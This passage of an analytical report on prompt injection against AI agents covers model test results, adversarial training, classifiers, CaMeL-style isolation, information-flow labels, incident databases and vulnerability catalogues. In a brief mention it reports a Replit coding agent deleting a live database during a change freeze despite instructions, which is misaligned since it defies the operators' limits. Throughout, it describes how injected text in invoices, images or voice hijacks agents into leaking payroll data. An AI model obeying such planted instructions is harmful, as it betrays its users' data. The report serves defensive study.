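The two coding rows use the same 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, the earlier attacker succeeded in under 3% of attempts and the stronger one in 91%, so the first figure reflected the attacker's weakness more than the model's resistance. Anthropic calls the stronger test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained its attacker on the same scenarios used for scoring, an advantage a criminal would not normally have. The browser attacks had the opposite bias, since the testers wrote them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adjust them for the newer ones.

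Resistance to injection has improved most clearly in computer use. Injection appears to have succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 11 of 14 scenarios in February, and it succeeded against Fable 5.1 in two of 14 by September. The attacker may have changed between the two tests.

Another safeguard makes the coding results harder to interpret. When a classifier suspects that a request involves hacking, Fable 5.1 hands it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger coding test, it handed over about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks were among these, and none were among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. That is encouraging, but the classifier did not divide the requests at random, so the ones it let through may have contained weaker attacks. Users are also still exposed to attacks that succeed through the older model.

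More capable models are not always more resistant to prompt injection. Without safeguards, the stronger coding attacker succeeded in only 19% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, well below its success rate against Fable 5.1. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for putting a reassuring headline above reported declines, including weaker protection against prompt injection.

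Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, which replaced Fable 5.1 in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from its own users less often than the other models tested, so resistance to injection and refusal of harmful work do not necessarily improve together.

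OpenAI's perfect score for the retrained GPT-5 Mini can't be compared with these figures because the attacks were different. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Training on more attacks

Developers collect injections that fool a model, then train the model to finish the user's task without following them. On 20 November, Zorz (2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on a larger collection of attacks were easier to hijack in three of four tests.

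A study by He and colleagues compared two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked the small open model Qwen3-4B across 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each set of injections, rewarding it for completing the user's task and not the attacker's. They tested both copies against three new kinds of attack on 40 AgentDojo cases. The worst of the three succeeded in 19 cases against the copy trained on PISmith's larger set and in 11 against the other copy.

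The other comparisons were much closer. PISmith's collection produced a weaker defence in both tests on Llama-3.1-8B, by only one case in the first and two in the second. Its collection for that model was only 7% larger. In the fourth test, which used a different training method on Qwen3-4B, PISmith's collection produced the better defence by one case. The 40 cases were a hard sample because, as Zorz explains, the researchers chose ones in which simple attacks had already fooled an unprotected Qwen3-4B.

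The study shows that the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to the protection they will provide. It doesn't show that adding attacks to a collection makes an agent weaker, because the two collections came from different attackers and so differed in content as well as size.

He et al. think the cause is repetition. An attacking model that discovers a trick, such as pretending the user's task is already complete, keeps earning reward by reusing it. PISmith and RL-Hammer both encourage variety, but they measure it by wording, which an attacker can vary without changing the trick. The agent then learns from thousands of versions of a few attacks.

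To correct this, the researchers built a system that describes each successful attack as a combination of known strategies. It gives the attacking model an extra reward:

extra reward = success × (1 − explained)

Success is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it fails. The second term runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully known strategies explain the attack. A successful attack that repeats a known strategy adds almost nothing to the score, while one that uses a new strategy adds close to 1. A language model assigns the second term, so the score depends on how well that model recognises new strategies.

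Agents trained this way resisted nearly all fixed attacks. Attackers with about 250 attempts still succeeded in up to four of the 40 difficult cases against the three models they targeted.

The training also preserved usefulness. Qwen3-4B completed 63 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks after training, compared with 60 before. Older methods can make agents less useful. When He and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to copy recorded answers, using RL-Hammer's attacks, the number of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 39 to 15. They suggest that such agents learn to give up whenever a document contains something that sounds like an order, and invoices contain many such phrases, including "pay within 30 days".

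### Classifiers and human approval

Developers can add a classifier, like the one that EchoLeak's email got past, without retraining the agent, and update it when new attacks appear.

Anthropic's classifiers have improved. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. The older safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 7.6%, and the newer ones reduced it to 1.4%.

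In the coding results for Fable 5.1, classifiers cut the share of successful attempts from 57% to 13%. But with 200 attempts at each scenario, the attacker still succeeded in 36 of 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the classifiers. That may be enough protection against an attacker who can send only one email before somebody notices, but it would do little against one who can first test hundreds of versions on their own copy of the product.

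Developers also have to decide what the software does when a classifier flags an email. Discarding the whole email would stop the payroll theft but leave the invoice out of the ledger. If the flag is a false alarm, as many from Zhang and colleagues' retrained pop-up detector were, the bookkeeper loses a genuine invoice for no benefit.

Anthropic's auto mode uses a second classifier to block dangerous tool calls. Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past both classifiers. If each let through one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in 100 would succeed. But their mistakes may well be related, because an injection that reads like an ordinary request from a colleague, as EchoLeak's email did, is likely to lead to tool calls that also look ordinary.

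Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code, so software makes many of the decisions that users once made. This may be an improvement, since few testers in the study Willison reported refused an obviously dangerous command. Human approval works best for rare, important actions that are shown in full, such as a payment to a new account.

Ariel Fogel, the OWASP contributor, also warns that controls designed for people can fail when an agent does the work. According to Poireault, Fogel described attacks in which a list of approved commands helped the attacker, because the agent needed only commands on that list. Fogel recommends limiting what a deceived agent can do and monitoring it with software that can react as fast as the agent acts.

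### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the best-known attempt to set such limits in advance. It doesn't try to make a model recognise injections. It uses two models and a conventional program, and keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. On the invoice, it would work like this:

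1. The bookkeeper asks the assistant to enter the latest invoice from the timber supplier. The planning model receives her request and a list of tools, but no emails.
2. The planning model writes a short program. The program finds the email, extracts the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, adds them to the ledger and tells the bookkeeper.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores the attachment without showing it to the planning model.
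4. A second model reads the attachment. It has no tools and can only fill in the three fields. If it obeys the planted line, it has no means of opening the payroll file or sending a message.
5. The interpreter labels the three values as coming from an outsider's email. Before each tool call it checks the labels against the firm's rules, which allow such values in the ledger.
6. The program ends. It contained no step that searched for the payroll or sent an email, so neither happened.

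The planted line might still make the second model report £12,000 when the invoice says £1,200, and the wrong amount would go into the ledger. CaMeL protects the choice of actions, but it can't guarantee that the model reads an outsider's document correctly.

The labels matter when the user's request depends on an outsider's text. Suppose the bookkeeper says, "Send the payroll summary to the address in this letter from the tax office." The program has a legitimate step that emails payroll data, and a forged letter can supply the address. The labels show the interpreter that the address came from the letter and that only certain people may see the payroll, so it can block the email or ask the bookkeeper to confirm the recipient.

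CaMeL has more difficulty when the user says only, "Complete the steps in this letter." The planning model can't write the steps without reading the letter, and reading it would let the letter's author influence the plan. The restriction that blocks an attacker's instructions therefore also prevents the agent from taking directions from a document, even when the user wants it to.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the 97 ordinary tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The first version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. The planning and checking also used nearly three times as many tokens. The guarantee covers only what the firm's rules forbid, so someone has to write those rules for every tool. Overly cautious rules will bring back constant requests for approval.

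That loss is small compared with those from some forms of training. But AgentDojo's tasks are mostly well defined, and the loss would probably be larger for an assistant that handles mainly open-ended requests.

### Tracking where information came from

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow tracking, an older technique from computer security. The software attaches labels to each piece of data and works out the labels for anything made from it. One label can record who is allowed to read the data. When the software combines two pieces, a and b, only people allowed to read both may read the result:

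readers(a + b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

Suppose the payroll is labelled as readable by the bookkeeper and the owner, and the invoice as readable by the bookkeeper, the owner and the supplier. A message that draws on both may go only to the bookkeeper and the owner, so the software would block an email to the supplier, whatever the model had been told and however harmless the message looked. Encoding the payroll in base64 wouldn't get around the block, because the label stays with the encoded version. An exit filter that examines only the destination or the wording doesn't have these labels.

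A second label records whether an outsider could have influenced the data. Combined data is trusted only if every part of it is. This can stop an agent from making a payment because of something it read in a stranger's email.

In an ordinary agent, the labels soon become too strict to be useful, because any output might depend on anything in the model's context. After the assistant has opened one outside email, the software has to treat everything the assistant writes as possibly influenced by an outsider. The software also has to block the assistant from sending anything it writes to a customer once it has opened the payroll.

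Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft tried to reduce this problem in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Their system, FIDES, can store a tool's result under a name and give the planning model only the name, so the context's labels don't change. If the planner needs a detail from the result, an isolated model can extract it in a restricted form. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES lets the planner choose each step as it goes, which suits tasks whose steps can't be predicted.

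Both systems need accurate labels. A large company might already mark its confidential files, but the building firm probably has years of unmarked documents in a shared folder. The assistant can't send a customer a price list if the software treats all of these documents as secret, but it can send out the payroll if the software treats them all as public.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's "Rule of Two" requires much less of developers. In Fogel's version, reported by Poireault, an agent should have no more than two of the three trifecta properties in any session that doesn't require human approval. Meta's own wording broadens the third property from communicating with outsiders to changing anything.

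The bookkeeper's assistant has all three properties, so the firm would have to remove one or require approval. The assistant could process invoices in a session with no access to confidential files, and answer payroll questions in another that can't open outside email. That would stop the invoice theft without any new software, but the assistant could no longer check a supplier's claim against confidential accounts and reply in the same session.

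The rule works only if the sessions are really separate. Notes carried from one session to the next could contain an attacker's instruction, as in MemoryTrap.

Fogel thinks the rule helps limit damage but is not a complete defence, and says researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties. For example, the hidden text in the CV can get the wrong candidate approved even if the agent has no private data to steal. When a task needs all three properties, the rule relies on human approval, which has its own weaknesses.

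### Pictures, voices and screens

AgentDojo's attacks are written text, so CaMeL's results there don't measure its protection against pictures or recordings. In principle, the medium shouldn't matter, because the model that reads the picture or recording can't act on instructions in it. CaMeL therefore wouldn't need to detect a faint line of text in a picture of an invoice, a pattern with no words, or a hidden command in a voicemail. This is an advantage over text filters and training on written attacks.

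CaMeL's protection depends on the software correctly identifying untrusted inputs. It treats the user's request as trusted, but a request can contain an outsider's material. If the bookkeeper drops a screenshot into the chat, the software might treat the whole picture as hers, much as Comet did with screenshots of web pages. Speech is even harder to handle because an attacker's command can play while the user is talking, so that both voices arrive through the trusted channel. The software would have to separate the speakers before it could label them, which Liu, Li and colleagues could not do reliably in a noisy room.

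The design is hard to apply to computer-use agents. They choose where to click based on what is on the screen, so a planner that can't see the screen can't determine which button to click next. But the screen can show a stranger's advertisement beside the user's private mail.

Foerster, Mullins and colleagues proposed a way around this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026). Their planner writes the whole plan before the system looks at the screen, with branches for what the agent might find, such as a login page or an error message, so text on the screen can't add a step. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models, a far greater loss than CaMeL's on AgentDojo.

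An attacker can also manipulate the screen, without injecting any instruction, so that the agent takes the wrong branch of its user's plan. If the plan says to close any cookie notice, the agent can follow it exactly and still click on whatever the attacker has put in a fake notice.

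## What AI incident databases record and leave out

AgentDojo and similar benchmarks measure how often attacks work on invented data. Finding out how often attacks have harmed real people requires collections of reported events. The best-known collections cover AI failures of every kind, and their labels describe who was hurt in more detail than how an attack worked.

### Four general collections

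The AI Incident Database groups public reports of the same event into one record and notes the harm. Outside organisations can add their own labels, and the database's *List of taxonomies* describes three such schemes. The scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) classifies harms for people who work on public policy, with fields such as the sector where the system was used. The Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) scheme covers the system's goal, technology and technical failure. MIT's scheme has fields for whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the act was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release.

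The OECD's monitor groups news stories by event and labels them by harm, severity, the people affected and place. It covers incidents as well as hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm. AIAAIC collects incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. People choose its entries and label them by risk, harm, sector, system and governance. The MIT AI Incident Tracker only relabels records from the AI Incident Database, so it leaves out any event missing from that database.

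If a newspaper reported the payroll theft at the building firm, a database editor could record the harm (loss of privacy), the industry (construction), the people affected (the firm's employees) and the town. The same four labels would fit if there had been no thief and the assistant had mistakenly sent the file to a stranger with the accountant's surname. These labels help an official decide which industries need attention, but an engineer trying to prevent a repeat needs to know how the instruction reached the assistant, what the assistant could open and how the file left the firm.

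MIT's label for intent would separate the theft from the accident. Its label for responsibility is harder to apply, because the thief wrote the instruction and the assistant sent the file. GMF's field for technical failure comes closest to what the engineer needs, but editors can fill it in only if someone has published the cause. Kumar and colleagues compared the four collections and found that the AI Incident Database partly covers the mechanism of an agent's failure, through optional schemes. The other three don't require it in their core fields, though an entry may describe it in prose.

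### A registry for agents

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to fill that gap. Its public page, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), calls it "CVE for agent incidents", meaning that each event gets a permanent number anyone can cite. When the researchers froze the collection for analysis on 5 September 2026, it held 487 records of events disclosed since 2022.

The researchers searched 17 kinds of source, including other incident databases, vulnerability advisories, researchers' blogs, the press and court filings. They found 602 candidates, which came to 487 records after they merged 115 duplicates. Every record needs a source that the researchers retrieved and a word-for-word quotation from it. They set aside another 52 leads that did not meet this requirement. Even an accurate quotation shows only that a source made a claim, and 30 of the 487 records rely on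 secondary reports.

The registry leaves out deepfakes, biased outputs and jailbreaks that produce only text. Each event counts once, so a malware campaign with thousands of victims counts the same as a test on one laptop.

Each record has separate labels for how the event became public and whether a real party suffered a consequence. The two labels are closely linked.

| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
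|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

The low figures for researchers' work are unsurprising, since most researchers attack their own accounts. There are five exceptions. In one demonstration, the researchers' code ran on the machines of 16 people who had not agreed to take part. Another record, classed as a responsible disclosure, describes an exposed release token that somebody used to publish an unauthorised package, which closely matches the theft from Cline.

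Another label records who acted. The agent itself took the consequential step in 380 records, the AI system was the target in 69, and a person acted on the system's output in 36. In the remaining two, a model only gave a response. The label distinguishes a lawyer filing a chatbot's invented citations from an agent deleting a database.

One person assigned or settled all the labels, and a second checked every record with the first person's answers in view, so nobody has measured whether two people working separately would agree. The researchers searched in English. Most published accounts also lack the details a defender would want. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held or failed, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record.

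The researchers also declare a commercial interest. They work for Anaconda, a software company that sells security products for agents, and a long list of agent failures helps to sell such products. Anaconda (2026) announced on 4 August that it had bought Enkrypt AI, the security company that hosts the registry. However, separating harm from demonstration makes the record look less alarming, and a company interested only in frightening customers would have published the total. The interest could still affect which events the staff look for and how they settle doubtful cases. A correction process independent of the employer was planned but not running when the collection was frozen. Enkrypt AI also asks people to contact it before reusing the data.

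### Why 24% is not a failure rate

Of the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. This figure is the most likely to be misquoted, because readers could easily mistake it for the probability that an agent does damage.

A failure rate would need the number of times people had used agents, including all the times nothing went wrong. The registry contains only events that somebody published, so its 24% depends on who publishes. The researchers' breakdown shows how. Attacks in the wild and failures without an adversary account for 94 of the 336 records, and 78 of those involved harm. Disclosures and demonstrations account for the other 242, with three cases of harm:

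(78 + 3) ÷ (94 + 242) = 81 ÷ 336 ≈ 24%

If researchers had published twice as many findings, with harm just as rare among them, the result would be:

(78 + 6) ÷ (94 + 484) = 84 ÷ 578 ≈ 15%

The share of records with realized harm would have fallen by more than a third without any agent becoming safer. Johann Rehberger's website Embrace The Red is the main source for 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm, and excluding those records raises the share to 31%. Excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

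The same problem weakens the evidence that autonomy makes agents dangerous. Harm followed in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems and 8% of those about assistants, but 76 of the 83 assistant records come from researchers, compared with 26 of the 59 for fully autonomous systems. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole catalogue so that every group had the same mix of disclosure routes, the rates were 45% for fully autonomous systems and 42% for assistants. Some of the groups used in that adjustment contain only one or two records, so the adjusted rates don't establish that autonomy is harmless either.

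Enkrypt AI's page is less careful than the paper in one place, where it suggests that the registry turns a claim such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" from an opinion into a query. A query can show whether the claim is true of the recorded incidents, but extending that result to agents in use is the kind of conclusion the paper warns against.

### What a benchmark of attacks misses

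Kumar and colleagues intend the registry mainly for checking whether tests cover the kinds of failure that have come to light. They tried this on InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that pairs each of 17 tools an agent might use for its user with each of 62 attacker cases, for a total of 1,054 tests. In every test, the attacker's instruction arrives in a tool's response.

The registry groups the agents and components involved in an event into 12 "surfaces". InjecAgent's cases correspond to three of them: 434 to office assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. None correspond to computer-use agents, MCP servers or stored memory. These matches are analogies, because InjecAgent runs all its cases in one generic test program.

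The larger gap concerns failures that need no attacker. The registry has 92 of these. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent on the programming service Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, after repeated instructions not to alter anything. An agent could resist all 1,054 of InjecAgent's attacks and still delete a database this way, so a firm that chose an assistant by its score on an injection benchmark would have no evidence about whether the assistant might send the payroll to the wrong accountant.

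This limits how people should use InjecAgent, but it isn't a flaw, because InjecAgent was designed to test injection. The 92 records also don't establish what share of future tests should cover accidents. People notice when a database disappears, so accidents of that kind may be easier to find.

### OWASP's ranking and its 7,714 records

Security practitioners have long treated prompt injection as the main risk in software built on language models. For the edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications published in August 2026, OWASP (2026) compared practitioners' opinions with a large body of records for the first time. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Automatic classifiers sorted 6,639 of them by type of risk, and the other 1,075 (14%) had too little detail to sort.

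Practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of each risk's final score, and the records made up one-quarter. The compilers chose this weighting because they feared that a single unusual year of data might override the judgement of hundreds of specialists. On a hypothetical scale from 0 to 10, a risk with 10 from the voters and 0 from the records would score 7.5, ranking above a risk with 5 from the voters and 10 from the records, which would score 6.25.

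Prompt injection benefited from that weighting. It came first for the third edition in a row, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would have missed the top ten if ranked on the records alone. Misinformation finished seventh, after ranking near the bottom in the votes and near the top in the records, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Sensitive information disclosure came second, and its rankings by votes and by records matched.

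OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This may be partly right, but the count can't confirm it, because it would also be low if few people attacked or if nobody noticed the attacks.

OWASP describes its evidence as thousands of real-world incidents, but much of it comes from vulnerability databases, whose entries may describe flaws that no attacker has ever exploited. Prompt injection's first place in OWASP's ranking is therefore good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but not of how many people have lost data.

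### Three events on the form

The table below shows what each scheme would record about EchoLeak, the Alibaba Cloud message and Trail of Bits' demonstration, in which a shrunken picture made Gemini CLI email out a user's calendar data. Kumar and colleagues published the labels for EchoLeak's outcome and autonomy. The other entries come from applying each scheme's definitions to the public accounts, and a different coder might reasonably change a few.

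| Scheme and field | EchoLeak | Picture sent to Gemini CLI | Alibaba Cloud's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD: type of event | Hazard | Hazard | Hazard at most |
| OECD: severity | Blank | Blank | Blank |
| OECD: people affected | Blank | Blank | Blank, or one developer |
| OECD: place | Blank | Blank | Unclear |
| MIT: responsible party | Human or AI | Human or AI | Human |
| MIT: intent | Intentional | Intentional | Intentional |
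| MIT: timing | After release | After release | After release |
| Registry: how it became public | Responsible disclosure | Research demonstration | In the wild |
| Registry: realized harm | No | No | No |
| Registry: surface | Office assistant | Coding agent | Probably coding agent |
| Registry: trigger | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |
| Registry: who acted | The agent | The agent | AI was the target |
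| Registry: autonomy | Assistant | Semi-autonomous | Unknown |
| Registry: safeguards | Email classifier, link filter and image policy, all bypassed | Approval switched off by default | Unknown |

The OECD's labels are nearly empty, because they describe damage and none of these events caused any that is known. MIT's are full but almost identical. Only the registry's fields separate an attempt on a stranger's agent from two demonstrations by researchers, which is the most important difference between the three. (The frozen collection can't include the Alibaba case, which came to light in December.)

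The Alibaba case still fits the registry awkwardly. The registry's vendor field suits a company whose AI product failed, but Alibaba supplied the instructions. The label "in the wild" also doesn't reflect the dispute over whether the message was an attack.

All three events have the same trigger label, although two used text and one used an image, so the label doesn't show the difference. None of the vocabularies in Kumar and colleagues' paper covers the form of the input. The registry keeps the original description of each trigger, so somebody could search it for "image" or "audio", but the results would depend on how each curator worded the entry. A command played aloud near a phone might get a different label, "physical environment".

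The AI Incident Database's list of taxonomies introduces three schemes with nine fields, which also don't record the medium that carried the injected instructions. GMF's technology field could identify a multimodal model, but attackers can send such a model ordinary text. An editor might note the medium in one of the further fields in CSET or GMF, but both schemes are optional, so the count would still be incomplete. OWASP's new edition extends prompt injection to instructions in images, audio and video, but it puts all media in one category, so a count of that category wouldn't separate them.

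These databases have no separate field for multimodal prompt injection, so nobody can use them to work out what share of injections arrive in images or audio, or whether that share is rising.

### Five explanations for a low count

A theft appears in a count of prompt injections only after several things have happened. If a is the number of attempts, s the share that succeed, d the share of successes that somebody detects, p the share of those that somebody publishes, and c the share of published cases that coders label as prompt injection, then:

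recorded thefts = a × s × d × p × c

Very different situations can give the same answer. Both rows here use invented numbers.

| Attempts | Succeed | Detected | Published | Labelled correctly | Recorded thefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 1 |
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 1 |

There were 100 thefts in the upper row and only 10 in the lower row. A reader who sees one record in the database can't tell which case produced it. Each of the usual explanations for low counts is that one of the five numbers is small.

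**Few attacks.** Attacks may be rare. Google found mostly amateur injections on the web, and criminals prefer cheaper methods. Both findings fit this explanation, though a search of web pages misses anything sent by email. Researchers could test it by running decoy assistants with invented mailboxes and payrolls and counting the injections they receive. The decoys would attract attacks sent to everybody, but probably not those aimed at a particular company.

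If OWASP is right that heavy spending on defence keeps injection out of the incident databases, the companies that run email filters and agents should have logs full of blocked attempts. Those logs would be the best evidence for its explanation, and a vendor could publish monthly totals without naming customers. The public evidence so far is mixed. Anthropic's tests show that training and classifiers reduce the success of attacks, but researchers kept finding new routes through Copilot after each repair. The explanation is weakest for attacks that use pictures and sound, which Invicti describes as increasingly viable and mostly undefended. If OWASP were right, these attacks should be the ones that appear in the databases, but the public record contains no confirmed theft by picture.

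Advait Patel, an engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, goes further than OWASP and treats the low count as a sign that defences are working. That reasoning is circular unless someone also knows how many attacks there were.

**Undetected attacks.** Of the registry's 110 records from the wild, 92 involved realized harm, although the great majority of single attempts fail in most tests of current models. If the registry recorded attempts in proportion, most of these records would be near misses. Since most are not, the pattern suggests that events are usually recorded because they cause visible damage. People notice a deleted database within minutes, but they may not notice that a payroll file has been copied, because the original is still in its folder.

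Companies could look for such thefts by placing false credentials in confidential files and watching for attempts to use them. Auditing old logs from a random sample of agents would be better, if the logs include what each agent had read. If auditors found several unreported thefts among a few hundred agents, that finding would explain far more of the gap than any argument about defences.

**Undisclosed attacks.** A company that discovers a data theft may fix the flaw and say nothing unless the law requires it to report. Kumar and colleagues cite a database of ordinary security breaches whose maintainers warn that its contents are skewed because the law requires disclosure of only some kinds of breach. Insurers and the firms that investigate breaches see both kinds. If they published totals by cause, comparing those with the public record would give a rough idea of how much companies don't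 disclose. Voluntary reporting would be less useful for counting incidents. NASA has long collected confidential reports of aviation safety problems. It merges reports of the same event but says the reports can't be used to estimate how often such problems occur.

**Unsuitable categories.** Some injections may already be in the databases under other names. EchoLeak would fit at least three entries on OWASP's list: prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, and improper output handling, which now covers software that automatically fetches images and other material mentioned in a model's answer. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* notes that OWASP emphasises how much these risks overlap. If classifiers gave each record a single label based on consequence rather than cause, they would have counted every theft of this kind as sensitive information disclosure,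 the second-ranked risk, and not as prompt injection, the first. Vulnerability catalogues have a similar problem.

This explanation takes the least work to test because the records already exist. People could label the entry, access and exit separately in a random sample of the 6,639 records, without seeing the classifiers' output. They could also try to trace the original reports behind some of the 1,075 records that had too little detail.

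The evidence is strongest that few incidents are recorded because attacks go undetected and existing categories fit them poorly. Several documented attacks left the user nothing to report, and the definitions in OWASP's list clearly overlap. There is also a serious possibility that few attacks have happened, especially through images and sound, since criminals have had little need for a difficult method while text still works. Relabelling incidents would resolve only the question of categories. To tell whether attacks are rare or just unnoticed, investigators need records of what agents read, and most published cases don't even list the agent's tools.

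## How security catalogues classify these attacks

Security specialists had their own catalogues long before anyone collected AI incidents. An entry doesn't require a victim, so EchoLeak has a permanent number and a severity score even though nobody has reported losing data to it. But the catalogues were developed for software faults that a programmer can correct, and the invoice attack may involve no such fault.

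### What each catalogue lists

The CVE list gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability a number and a short record, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and large vendors such as Microsoft and Amazon do so for their own products.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a list maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, catalogues kinds of mistake. SQL injection has a single entry, no matter how many products it has affected. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

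MITRE also maintains ATLAS, which lists techniques that attackers use against AI systems. AI Security Platform's *Last Week in AI Security* (2026) reports that ATLAS added techniques for attacking agents in its first update of 2026. The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications describes ten broad risks and is separate from OWASP's list for LLM applications. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) covered the agentic list's release in December 2025.

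| Catalogue | What one entry describes | Closest entries for the payroll theft |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | A flaw in a particular product | None, unless somebody finds a flaw in the assistant's software |
| CWE | A kind of weakness | CWE-1427 (prompts built from outside data), CWE-1426 (unchecked model output), CWE-250 (unnecessary privileges) |
| ATLAS | An attacker's technique | Indirect prompt injection; exfiltration through an agent's tool calls |
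| OWASP's agentic list | A broad risk | Agent Goal Hijack; Tool Misuse and Exploitation |

OWASP's ten risks are broad, and Kumar and colleagues gave at least one of the ten codes to all 451 registry records within the list's scope. Full coverage was easier to achieve because a record can have several codes and the researchers wrote the rules for assigning them.

In April 2026 MITRE's *CWE VIEW* grouped the 17 weaknesses that matter most for AI products. Only four are specific to AI, and the other 13 are older but still useful. For example, CWE-918 covers a server that fetches an address supplied by an outsider, as Bing did in SearchLeak.

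CWE-1039, the entry that mentions images and sound, fits multimodal injection poorly. It covers inputs altered so that software recognises the wrong thing, such as a doctored photograph that a classifier mislabels. A model that follows instructions printed in faint type on an invoice has recognised the words correctly, so the entry does not describe its failure.

### An entry that may exclude indirect injection

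MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish user input from the developer's instructions. Its first example is a chatbot that explains the difference between two weaknesses, which the user enters by number. An attacker adds a request for a pirate poem after one of the numbers, and the programmer fixes this by accepting only input in the right format. That fix wouldn't work for an invoice, because a supplier may legitimately write almost anything in it.

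According to a note in the entry, the root cause may be a different weakness if the prompt includes third-party material that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". The note remains in version 5.0. Indirect prompt injection, the most common way to attack an agent, may therefore belong elsewhere in CWE, but the note doesn't specify where.

The entry's advice is also optimistic. It rates removing dangerous characters from the input as highly effective, although EchoLeak's email could have passed for ordinary correspondence. It also claims that extra instructions in the system prompt significantly reduce the risk, but Nasr, Carlini and colleagues later defeated carefully worded prompts with attacks designed for them.

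When Microsoft published EchoLeak's record in June 2025, CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection, had existed for seven months. CVEfeed's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft first filed the flaw under CWE-77, command injection. The current record uses CWE-74, which covers injection of every kind. Both are broader categories that include CWE-1427, so neither is exactly wrong, but a search for CWE-1427 won't find EchoLeak, the best-known prompt injection flaw.

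Some flaws catalogued under CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, don't belong there. In December 2026, CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, listed 32 CVE records under this entry. One concerns IBM i, an operating system for business computers, which could load a user's code with administrator privileges. vuln.today's page for the same entry lists a similar fault in installation software from Johnson Controls. Neither description mentions a language model. Both faults match CWE-427, which covers programs that search for files in unsafe places, so someone probably mistyped 427 as 1427. In a collection this small, a few such errors can change a trend.

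### Calculating EchoLeak's score

A CVE record usually includes a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). An assessor chooses a value for each of eight metrics, and CVSS turns the values into a score. The table shows Microsoft's choices for EchoLeak under CVSS version 3.1, as GCVE (2025) reproduces them, with the weight of each. The record lists these values as one line of abbreviations, called a vector, which starts AV:N/AC:L.

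| Metric | Microsoft's choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | 0.85 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | Low | 0.22 |
| Availability (A) | None | 0 |

The four weights at the top measure how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw:

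exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.887

The three at the bottom measure the damage:

combined loss = 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0) = 0.6568

Scope is "changed" when a flaw in one component harms something beyond that component's own security boundary. The formula for that case is:

impact = 7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ ≈ 4.717

score = 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) ≈ 9.292

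CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, which gives 9.3, a critical flaw.

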